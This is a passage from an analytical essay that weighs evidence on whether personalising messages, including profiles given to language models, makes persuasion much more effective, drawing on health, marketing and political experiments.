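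A matched message can do better than another message because it is good or because the other one is bad. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) ran two experiments to separate these possibilities in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*

In the first, 689 American adults read about a chance to volunteer at a recycling centre. Six versions of the message mentioned drawbacks that threatened a particular reason for volunteering. For example, people who volunteer in order to learn might read that the supervisor could give them inaccurate information. The seventh version mentioned only general drawbacks. Intention to volunteer was 0.51 standard deviations lower than among readers of the seventh version when the message threatened one of the reader's less important motives, and 0.78 lower when it threatened an important one.

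The second experiment tested matches as well as mismatches. A sample of 1,101 Americans, spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, saw one of three advertisements for an invented charity that worked to reduce crime. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative one neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral one meetings with community leaders. The liberal and conservative versions also described the charity's goals in openly political terms.

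The statistical model predicted that, compared with the neutral advertisement, the conservative one would lower moderate liberals' rating of the charity by 1.05 standard deviations and the liberal one would raise it by only 0.07. Without the neutral version, the researchers would have seen a difference of 1.12 and might have credited all of it to good matching, when about 94 per cent of it came from the mismatched advertisement lowering the rating. Matched advertisements did significantly better than neutral ones only among people with strong political views.

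The fitted results also allow a rough estimate of what tailoring perfectly to people's politics would have achieved. If the charity had known everyone's politics and shown each person whichever of the three advertisements the model predicted would work best, the average rating would have been only about 0.06 standard deviations higher than if everyone had seen the neutral version. This estimate assumes that participants were spread evenly across the political scale.

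This calculation covers one trait and three advertisements. The researchers also designed the political versions to provoke people in a polarised country, so other mismatches may do less damage. A persuader who chose a better trait or wrote better messages could gain more than 0.06. Still, much of the value of knowing an audience may lie in avoiding messages that offend it, and a careful writer can often do that with one neutral text.

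The evidence on tailoring depth and motives is the most serious problem for premise 2. Most health programmes did not match messages to people's motives, and programmes that tailored more deeply sometimes did better, so the programmes' results cannot show how well the best possible tailoring would work.

### Habit, cost and access

Some behaviour may barely respond to messages of any kind. A smoker can accept every argument for quitting and still be addicted. A woman might want a mammogram but be unable to get an appointment outside her shifts. Where that is true, tailoring can add little, because even a very persuasive message would change few people's behaviour.

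Genetic testing is one way to examine this, because few facts are more personal than a risk estimate based on someone's own DNA. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined trials in which one group of adults received such estimates. It covered studies published up to February 2015 and included only randomised trials and trials with a similar method of allocation.

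Estimates of genetic risk had no significant effect on smoking, diet, physical activity, drinking, use of medication, sun protection, or attendance at screening and support programmes. In other studies, some people behaved less healthily after learning that their risk was low. Hollands and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support hopes that genetic risk information could play a major role in motivating people to change.

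These results show that very personal information can have little effect, but not why. Habit, cost and access are plausible reasons. A risk estimate may also be a poor message, because smokers already broadly know the risk and the estimate doesn't include advice on how to stop. A programme that used the same person's reasons for smoking might do better, as the closely tailored success stories did. Some health behaviour can change, since mammography rates rose substantially in the Japanese trial of matched reminders.

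Where practical obstacles explain the small gain, a persuader who knows more about someone can do little about those obstacles with words alone. A system that knew Helen's shifts could find her an early appointment, but that would be practical help, not a more persuasive message. But Helen can change her mind about mammograms without travelling anywhere or breaking a habit, so the same obstacles would not necessarily limit how far a model could change her beliefs.

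## When a small average gain sets an upper limit

Under Premise 2, past results set an upper limit. This is true only if existing systems came close to the most that tailoring could add.

### The most that tailoring can add

Suppose the clinic has two letters, one about pain and one about cost. Half the women on its list fear the pain, like Helen, and the other half worry about the cost. The table gives two invented sets of effects, in percentage points added to the share of women who book.

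| Case | Letter | Women afraid of pain | Women worried about cost | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About pain | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A | About cost | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | About pain | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | About cost | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

In case A, sending either letter to everyone adds four points. If each woman gets the letter that works better for her, the average gain rises to six points, so tailoring can add at most two. In case B, the two groups also respond differently, but the letter about pain works better for both, so the clinic does best by sending it to everyone, and tailoring adds nothing.

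The general rule is:

maximum gain = average effect when each person gets the message that is best for them − average effect of the single best message for everyone.

The computer scientists Zhaoqi Li and Emma Brunskill published a test for estimating the benefit of personalising in the journal *Science* in July 2026. Stanford's *Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization* (2026) gives Brunskill's example of job training. Young workers might gain more from it than older ones, but if everyone's wages rise, everyone should get the training. Personalising helps mainly when the standard treatment harms some people or does nothing for them. When Li and Brunskill applied their test to efforts to get people to finish an online course, the range of plausible benefits from personalising included zero.

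### A simple model

In practice, the clinic has to predict which letter will work best for each woman. A simple model shows how the quality of these predictions affects the gain. It is an illustration, and it makes four assumptions:

- There are *K* messages, all equally good on average.
- Each person's response to each message differs from the average by a personal deviation. These deviations follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and a person's deviation for one message reveals nothing about their deviation for another.
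- The system predicts every deviation. Its predictions also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho) with the true deviations. A system that guesses has a ρ of 0, and a perfect one has a ρ of 1.
- Each person gets the message with the highest prediction.

Put the predictions on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A message with a prediction of *z* then has an expected true deviation of ρ × *s* × *z*. The system picks the highest of *K* predictions, so its expected gain is

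gain = ρ × *s* × *e*(*K*),

where *e*(*K*) is the expected largest of *K* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Because the messages are equally good on average, this is also the gain over the single best message. A perfect system would gain *s* × *e*(*K*), which is the upper limit.

### What a gain of 0.16 implies

In the exercise trials that Hao and colleagues combined, tailored messages beat generic ones by 0.16 standard deviations. Suppose the tailoring systems chose among ten messages, and the generic message was as good on average as any of the ten. The table shows what the result would imply if the systems had predicted well or badly.

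| ρ of the old systems | Implied *s* | Upper limit with 10 messages | Upper limit with 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

If ρ was 0.8, the old systems already achieved four-fifths of the gain possible with ten messages, and perfect predictions would raise it only from 0.16 to 0.20. If ρ was 0.2, perfect predictions would raise the gain to 0.80, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Using a hundred messages instead of ten would multiply either limit by about 1.6.

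Researchers can therefore use an observed gain to set an upper limit on future gains only if they know how well the old systems predicted, or can measure *s* directly. The usual trial doesn't provide either one. To calculate ρ, researchers would need to know how Helen would have responded to letters she never received.

The spread of outcomes can help show whether a message affected people differently. If it helps some people a lot and puts others off, outcomes should vary more among those who received it than among those who received nothing. Suppose people's deviations from the average effect are unrelated to how they would have behaved without the message. An *s* of 0.52 would then increase the standard deviation of the outcome by about 13 per cent, which a trial with several hundred people in each group could detect. An *s* of 0.13 would increase it by less than 1 per cent.

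### Better messages and similar messages

Real messages are rarely all equally good. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, derived a formula for two messages that allows for this. With an *s* of 0.2 and two equally good messages, the upper limit is 0.11. If one message is better by 0.2 on average, the limit falls to 0.04, because that message works better for most people. The persuader then gains mainly by sending the better message to everyone.

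For the same reason, adding messages can reduce the gain from tailoring. In some of Shchetkina and Berman's simulations, most messages were equally good and a few were much better or worse. Adding messages made it more likely that one would be outstanding, and it is hard to do better by tailoring than by sending everyone an outstanding message.

People's responses to different messages may also be similar. A woman who dislikes one letter from the clinic may dislike them all. If the correlation between a person's deviations for any two messages is *c*, the gain shrinks to

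ρ × *s* × √(1 − *c*) × *e*(*K*).

With a *c* of 0.8, a hundred messages have an upper limit of 1.12 × *s*, which is less than the 1.54 × *s* for ten unrelated ones. A language model can write a thousand messages as easily as ten, but a thousand rewordings of one argument would probably have a high *c*. Even a thousand unrelated messages would have a limit only about 30 per cent higher than a hundred unrelated ones, since *e*(1,000) is 3.24.

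A shortage of suitable content can still limit a system. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, studied an educational technology platform that personalised what its users saw. The benefits were greatest in the first weeks and shrank as users ran out of the content that suited them best. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the supply of content, rather than the sophistication of the algorithm, became the main constraint. A model that wrote new material could loosen that constraint if the material differed enough from what users had already seen.

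### Reminders about flu vaccination

Shchetkina and Berman applied their model to two large experiments in which Milkman and colleagues had tested text messages encouraging flu vaccination. One covered 689,693 people and tested 22 texts about getting vaccinated at Walmart, an American retail chain with pharmacies. The other covered 74,811 people with upcoming appointments at two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, and tested 19 texts. On average, the texts raised vaccination rates by about two percentage points compared with groups that received no text.

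Shchetkina and Berman used 70 per cent of each data set to train five statistical methods to choose a text for each person. To test each method, they looked at the people in the remaining 30 per cent who happened to have received the text it would have chosen for them. At Walmart, 32.4 per cent of these people got vaccinated under the best method, compared with 31.2 per cent of those who received the single best text. That difference could be due to chance. In the Penn-Geisinger experiment, the figures were 37.3 and 31.5 per cent.

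The second result is surprisingly large, since choosing the right text appears to have added nearly six points when sending a text at all added only about two. The true gain is probably smaller, because this result comes from the most successful of the five methods, and the other four gained between about one and three and a half points. If the groups were of equal size, the result is also based on only about 1,100 people.

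The same analysis allows a rough estimate of *s*. Shchetkina and Berman measured how much predicted vaccination rates varied between people who received the same text, and found a standard deviation of 0.267 in the Penn-Geisinger experiment and 0.078 at Walmart. Much of this variation doesn't help in choosing a text, because some people are likely to get vaccinated whichever text they receive. The correlation between a person's predicted outcomes under different texts was 0.80 in the Penn-Geisinger experiment and 0.61 at Walmart.

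Multiplying by √(1 − *c*) leaves the part that depends on the text, which is about 12 percentage points for Penn-Geisinger and 5 for Walmart. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 32 per cent has a standard deviation of about 47 points, and dividing by that gives an *s* of roughly 0.26 for Penn-Geisinger and 0.10 for Walmart. The Penn-Geisinger figure is probably an overestimate, because the predictions for each text came from only a few thousand people, and errors in them would make a person's responses to different texts look less alike than they are.

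Most of the difference between the two experiments came from what the researchers knew about the recipients. The Penn-Geisinger data included smoking, weight, marital status and past flu vaccinations, which the Walmart data lacked. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the information that both data sets contained, the Penn-Geisinger figure of 0.267 fell to 0.089, close to Walmart's. Some of that fall is unrelated to the choice of text, because past vaccination predicts future vaccination whichever text people receive. Still, a researcher with only the Walmart data might have concluded that people hardly differ, when the data did not record the relevant differences.

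### Political messages

Political campaigns offer more direct evidence about opinions. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that political scientists have consistently found that political advertisements have small and uniform effects. If the effects really were uniform, *s* would be close to zero.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). Microtargeting usually means using several pieces of data about people to choose which political messages to show them. The researchers imitated a campaign in two stages, according to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first, more than 23,000 people in an online survey either watched one of many video advertisements or received only basic information about a policy. Some advertisements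 were about the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and others were about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best for whom.

In the second stage, more than 5,000 new participants received basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall, or one that the model chose for them using between one and four of their characteristics, such as party, age or moral values. Comparing the model's choices with the single best advertisement measures the gain from the rule at the start of this section.

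Choosing advertisements by one characteristic of the viewer was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. If the best advertisement had raised support for a policy by three percentage points, the targeted ones would have raised it by up to about five. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

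These results show that people differ in which advertisement moves them, and that the differences can be large compared with the effect of an advertisement. They also show that more personal data does not always raise ρ. The other characteristics may have had little to do with which advertisement worked, or 23,000 people may have been too few to learn how four characteristics combine when there are many advertisements to compare. Only the first problem would still limit a persuader who had data from more people.

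Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, used large online experiments to study which political messages work. Messages from real campaigns had very small effects on average, but one message could be many times more effective than another with the same aim. None of the theories Hewitt tested reliably distinguished strong messages from weak ones. Hewitt also examined moral reframing, which means rewording an argument to suit a group's values, for example by presenting an environmental policy to conservatives as patriotic. The expected differences between groups were unreliable and varied by issue.

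This resembles case B, in which one letter was better for everyone. A campaign in that position would gain more by testing many messages on a random sample and sending the best one to everyone, without needing any information about the recipients. Tappin and colleagues may have found a benefit where Hewitt found mixed results because their model learned from data which groups responded to which advertisement, whereas moral reframing relies on a theory to predict this.

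### Differences within groups

Most of this evidence compares groups of people who share recorded characteristics. These groups can respond alike on average even when the people within them respond differently. Suppose the clinic knows only whether a woman is a bus driver or a teacher. If half the women in each job fear the pain and half worry about the cost, the two letters will do equally well within each job. The clinic would see no reason to tailor, although in case A it could add two points by asking each woman what worried her.

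In the model, the variance *s*² is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. If recorded characteristics account for 10 per cent of *s*², the standard deviation between groups is √0.1 × *s*, or about a third of *s*. A system that used only these characteristics could not have a ρ above 0.32. One that could also predict the differences within groups might gain up to about three times as much.

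In marketing research, Iyengar, Park and Sisodia (2026) note in *Customer Prototypicality and the Effectiveness of Segment-Level Personalization* that customers in the same market segment still differ in their responses by enough to matter to a business.

*Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) measured individual differences by testing the same people repeatedly. In the first experiment, 179 students rated science fiction novels, each shown with a note giving a reason for its selection. Some notes appealed to the book's popularity (such as "Over a million copies sold!"), while others appealed to authority or scarcity or served as controls. Appeals to popularity raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41 per cent of the students. Each estimate rested on only a few ratings, so it was uncertain, and the effect was clearly below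 zero for only 13 per cent.

A second experiment followed 70 students over three weekly sessions and found that the differences between students were largely stable, so passing moods could not explain those differences. Personality measures accounted for only a small part of the variation. Rating a novel matters much less than deciding about a mammogram or a vote, so *s* may be smaller for those decisions. But if the same pattern holds, trials that tailor messages to a few measured traits will show only a small part of what tailoring could achieve.

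The evidence on *s* therefore only partly supports premise 2. Messages often differ more in overall quality than in whom they suit, and extra data about voters did not improve the choice between advertisements. But the flu experiments and the novel ratings show that measured traits can miss much of the variation between people.

Researchers could measure *s* better by sending the same people several randomly chosen messages over time. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) presents a statistical method for analysing repeated marketing campaigns of this kind. It separates differences between customers from differences in the campaigns' design and timing. A clinic that randomly varied its screening reminders from year to year could use a similar method to find out whether Helen consistently responds to a different kind of letter than her neighbours do.

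## What models gain from knowing a person's profile

Premise 3 likens personalising models to health tailoring systems. Researchers can test it by giving a model facts about some participants but not others, with the same model and otherwise identical instructions. Helen's clinic could do this with a chatbot that discusses mammograms. If the clinic gave the chatbot the age, job and family situation of a random half of the women, any difference in bookings between the halves would be the gain from that information.

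Few studies of AI persuasion have looked at personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one that explicitly used it. The largest tests outside that review concern political opinions.

### Political opinions

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4, then the most powerful publicly available model, to write 200-word messages on four issues: digital privacy, sanctions against China, renewable energy and support for NATO. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, such as age, gender and party. Others read a message tailored to the wrong characteristics, or the model's best message for a general audience.

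Averaged over the four issues, correctly tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and general ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics moved opinions by 3.12 points. On sanctions against China, tailored messages were clearly less effective than general ones, moving opinions by 7.29 points compared with 11.94. Each extra characteristic used for tailoring added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

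Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in these groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes, so they describe their result as a possible lower bound on what models can do. In the simple model of tailoring, such errors would mean a low ρ, and a language model that understood people better could gain more from tailoring.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments from May 2024. One asked 1,862 Americans about immigration, and the other asked 1,819 about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position. One group read a generic message, and another read a message that drew on demographic and political information collected at the start of the survey. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored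 kind had no detectable advantage.

The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more. They could have missed a gain of one point, even though it would have been a quarter or more of the total effect.

Argyle and colleagues also examined how GPT-4 used the information, with software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The full texts of the generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped strongly. GPT-4 had mostly presented the same arguments differently. In the Hawkins scheme, this is closer to contextualisation than to content matching, so the result provides little evidence about a model that finds and answers the objection that matters most to a person.

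A much larger project measured the gain more precisely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models hold conversations with a total of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalising:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
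- They trained models further on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party.
- They used a second model, trained on the same information, to choose among at least 12 draft replies at each turn the one most likely to persuade that person.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. By comparison, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29.

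The model in the comparison condition had no profile, but conversations lasted seven turns on average, so it could still learn what a participant thought and respond to it. The 0.43 points are the additional gain from having the information in advance. Health trials that compare a tailored leaflet with a generic one are different because neither leaflet can respond to its reader.

Personalisation can also look effective in studies without a comparison group. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for a leading candidate in the American or Polish presidential election or the Canadian federal election. Yazan and colleagues recount that three of the experiments personalised answers to participants' stated political preferences. An analysis after the fact identified personalisation as the most effective strategy.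 A fourth experiment added a group whose answers were not personalised, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The earlier result may have arisen because conversations with more personalisation also differed in other ways. For example, more engaged participants may have given the model more information to use.

### What the debates with GPT-4 compared

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They paired 900 participants with either GPT-4 or another person for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

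When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of moving a participant towards its side were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a human opponent who had no personal information. This headline figure therefore combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and of giving GPT-4 the facts.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human without personal information |
|---|---|
| Human with personal information | 15.7% lower (not significant) |
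| GPT-4 without personal information | 21.9% higher (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal information | 81.2% higher |

Dividing the two GPT-4 results (1.812 / 1.219) gives an odds ratio of about 1.49 for personalisation alone, or about 49 per cent higher odds. By the formula used earlier for odds ratios, this is a *d* of about 0.22. Salvi and colleagues report a *P* value of 0.04 for this comparison, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. That value implies a plausible range from almost no gain to slightly more than double the odds.

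In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, the debates tended to harden participants' support for the side they had to defend. Some of the apparent gain from personalisation may therefore come from avoiding this reaction, which people might not have when they read or chat without defending a position. Salvi and colleagues also found that features of the texts, such as their length, tone and use of analytical language, were very similar with and without personalisation. If the personal facts helped, they probably did so through the choice of arguments, which these measures would largely miss.

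Later researchers have sometimes misread the 81.2 per cent figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. In that paper's own experiment, every persuasive text was personalised, and only the control group received unpersonalised texts, which were neutral. That design can compare models, but it cannot show how much personalisation contributed.

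### Ratings, prices and donations

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports gains from personalisation in seven smaller studies with 1,788 participants. The researchers asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write short messages for people with particular personality traits, values or motives. For example, an iPhone advertisement might address someone outgoing and enthusiastic, or someone reserved and quiet. In most of the studies, the researchers tested whether people preferred the message that matched their profile. Of 33 tests, 20 showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

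One set of messages was about health. ChatGPT wrote exercise advertisements for people who focus on achieving good outcomes and for people who focus on preventing bad ones. The 192 participants tended to slightly prefer the version that matched their focus, but the effect was not statistically significant. The matched version was also compared with a mismatched one, so any difference could come from the mismatch, as with the crime charity's advertisements.

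Only the last of the seven studies compared personalised messages with generic ones. The researchers knew the personalities of its 297 participants from earlier surveys. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both based on that person's most distinctive trait. People who saw the personalised Rome advertisement first gave ratings that were, on average, 0.31 standard deviations higher than those from people who saw a generic one first. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the trainers, the difference in ratings was 0.12 standard deviations and not significant.

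These outcomes are ratings and hypothetical prices, so they don't show whether people changed their minds or bought anything. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found an advantage for political advertisements that matched people's personalities, but their experiments did not measure attitude change directly either.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured both ratings and real donations. Participants read six short social media posts asking for money for cancer charities, and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Human writers and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had written the posts either for a general audience or for one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Writing for a group is targeting rather than tailoring, which adapts a message to an individual. Some participants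 were deliberately shown posts written for a group other than their own.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts written for the reader's group raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, they attracted 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts (*d* = 0.12), a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post. This result averages over human and AI writers. The human writers in the second experiment were new and wrote for people like themselves, whereas the AI posts came from the first experiment. The gain did not detectably differ between the two kinds of writer, but the data do not establish that GPT-4.5's own personalisation raised donations.

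The ratings in the second experiment give little reason to think that readers found GPT-4.5's targeted posts more convincing than its generic ones. On a seven-point scale, people rated correctly targeted posts 4.93, generic posts 4.94, and posts written for the wrong group 4.55. Across both experiments, the correlation between a post's rating and the money it received was between 0.34 and 0.38, so ratings are related to behaviour but too weakly to replace measuring it directly.

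### Which facts about a person matter

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the personality studies, explain the disappointing political results differently. In a 2024 letter about Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, they argued that GPT-4 had not personalised its messages enough and had used the wrong information. Knowing that someone is a 58-year-old woman reveals little about what matters to her. If people give little weight to their age or ethnicity when they think about an issue, a message that mentions either should not persuade them more. In their view, personality, values and moral beliefs would be more useful.

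Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, developed this into a framework that classifies experiments by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the personalisation and how people receive the message. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) illustrates the point with an advertiser who might show a science fiction fan a fantasy film because the genres are similar, without knowing that the fan can't stand dragons and elves. The article also warns that people may find very detailed personalisation invasive. But its claim that individualised messages generally beat generic ones is hard to reconcile with the large political experiments.

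Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their experiment did not show that AI personalisation could never work. But they objected to calling demographics a poor basis for political messages, since age, race and party strongly influence political attitudes. Campaigns can also get this information easily, whereas they rarely know a voter's personality. They added that their experiment measured changes in attitude, which several studies using psychological traits did not.

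Two experiments from 2026 help show when a profile is useful. Both used GPT-5.4, mentioned participants' backgrounds openly, and kept the underlying evidence or arguments the same. One found a clear gain and the other a loss.

In the first study, *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. No ranking was objectively correct. A model then argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and participants ranked the companies again. For half of them, the researchers also gave the model a profile covering age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and personal values, and told it to connect every reply to a fact about the participant's life. For example, it used someone's income and household to explain what was at stake in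 choosing one company over another.

When the model had the participant's profile, 59.2 per cent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent when it did not. The odds of moving further towards the model's ranking were 2.04 times as high with the profile, with a confidence interval from 1.23 to 3.38. Matching the model's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. The gain from the profile is notable because the model in the comparison group already had each participant's initial ranking and the reasons for it.

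However, the profile made almost no difference to how likely participants said they were to invest. Their answers shifted towards the model's preferences by 27.6 points with the profile and 27.4 without it, on a scale from −200 to 200. The companies were about equally attractive, so participants could reorder them without changing their opinion of any one much. The same profile might do less to change a firm opinion.

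Yazan and colleagues tested personalisation in an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. An AI assistant argued that experts had set aside too much money for the risks of an imaginary flood barrier. When the assistant's tone was neutral, using analogies from participants' work, studies or hobbies reduced its effect on their confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale. When its tone was warm, with praise and emojis, the estimates imply that personalisation increased the effect by about four points. The neutral assistant without personalisation persuaded people most, although its lead over the warm, personalised one was not statistically significant.

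Unlike confidence, people's decisions showed no detectable effect of personalisation. Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had used.

A likely reason the two experiments had different results is that the personal facts were relevant to the decision in only one of them. Income and household affect how much risk a person can afford to take with investments. A hobby has nothing to do with the budget for a flood barrier, and the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this extra material may have diluted the arguments. Similarly, a chatbot that explained a mammogram to Helen by comparing it to the brakes on her bus would use a fact about her without addressing her fear of pain.

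This supports part of Teeny and Matz's argument, since the choice of facts appears to matter. It does not show that psychological traits work better than demographics, because Rahman and colleagues gave the model both at once. The large political project by Hackenburg and colleagues also counts against a simple version of the argument. They gave the models people's own reasons for their opinions, which are more specific to the issue than age or gender, and still found a gain of less than one point. In the meta-analysis of motivational matching, measuring people's motives also worked only slightly better than inferring them from group membership.

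A better test would randomly assign people to the same model given their demographics, their values, or neither. It would then measure their opinions and decisions rather than their ratings of the message.

### The gains compared with the health record

The health trials mostly report standardised effects (*d*), while the political experiments report percentage points, so their results are not directly comparable. Converting points to *d* requires the standard deviation of the opinions, which varies from study to study. If it is 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to a *d* of only 0.017, which is smaller than the health figure of 0.16, equivalent to four points.

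The table converts results in points using that assumption and odds ratios using the earlier formula. The converted values show only the rough size of each effect.

| Experiment | What the model knew | Outcome | Difference due to personal information | Rough *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Opinion | −1.37 points (not significant) | −0.05 |
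| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political facts | Opinion | None detected; about 2 points detectable | Probably below 0.08 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, with nine further facts in some versions | Opinion | +0.43 points | 0.02 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Opinion after a debate | Odds 49% higher | 0.22 |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Rating of an advertisement | Higher for Rome; not significant for trainers | 0.31 and 0.12 |
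| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Donation, human and AI posts combined | +2.6% of the bonus | 0.12 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographic facts and values | Movement towards the model's ranking | Odds 104% higher | 0.39 |
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | Work, studies or hobbies | Loss of confidence in experts | −7 points | −0.28 |

The most precise estimate is close to zero, and the largest gains come from much smaller experiments. Small studies also tended to have the largest effects in Hao and colleagues' exercise trials. Chance could explain part of the pattern here too, although the debate and stock experiments followed preregistered plans. Those experiments also used different tasks from the political conversations, so a profile may really have helped more in them.

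Giving a model a short profile of a person probably adds less to its influence on political opinions than tailoring adds to health messages on average. This may be because the model's untailored messages are already stronger than generic health messages. A printed leaflet about exercise may not suit an inactive reader, and it cannot answer her questions. Even without a profile, a model can argue well on almost any subject and respond to what a person says.

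Premise 3 is therefore right that personal information usually gives a model only a small advantage, at least when the information is a short profile and the conversation lasts a few minutes. But the premise is less reliable when applied to every task. The stock experiment suggests that relevant facts about a person can influence their choice between similar options, and the flood barrier experiment shows that irrelevant facts can make a model less persuasive.

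The political results also indicate that banning such profiles would achieve little by itself. If a model moves opinions by 8.34 points without a profile and by 0.43 points more with one, removing the profile reduces the model's effect by about 5 per cent.

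## What models gain from memory, feedback and sensors over time

A list of nine facts and a ten-minute conversation are poor substitutes for an assistant that Helen has used every day for a year. Such an assistant could remember how her last mammogram went and learn which of its suggestions she tends to follow. If she wore a smartwatch, it could also use her heart rate. Short experiments would miss any gain that builds up slowly, which is a serious objection to premise 3. In the simple model of tailoring, months of data could raise ρ, the accuracy with which a system predicts what will move a person.

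### Five days of advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested two ways of giving a language model personal knowledge about its users. Participants talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, and another group's model received a summary of a long survey about their background, personality and life. A control group's model had no personal information and started afresh each day. The analysis covers 992 people who completed all five sessions.

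Participants noticed the personalisation, but most changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the model, rated it as more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. The table shows how the personalised groups differed from the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

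| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model, averaged over sessions | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Willingness to follow its advice, first session | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.17* | +0.10 |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* |
| Regret about sharing information or other decisions | +0.08 | +0.13 |

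Personalisation at first made people less willing to follow the model's advice. The figures for advice exaggerate this somewhat, because the researchers divided by the variation left after allowing for stable differences between people. Measured against the full spread of answers, the gaps for the memory and survey groups are both about a quarter of a standard deviation. The memory group's model had no stored memories on the first day, so its gap probably came from the instructions on how to personalise, which the survey group's model also had. Willingness rose in all groups over the following days, and fastest in the survey group, whose gap had roughly halved by the end.

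A separate test measured over-reliance on AI. After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for each plausible one. An AI assistant offered 20 ideas, half of them impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more of the impossible ideas. The memory group accepted about half a plausible idea more, on average, which could reflect greater trust in the assistant. However, this was one of many exploratory comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

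Memory may also have led people to reveal more. Participants in all groups disclosed more as the days passed, but the number of disclosures grew faster in the memory group. Disclosures averaged 3.34 in that group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People in the memory group did not report being more open, so they may not have noticed. If this happens outside experiments, a model with memory would gradually collect more of the information it needs to personalise.

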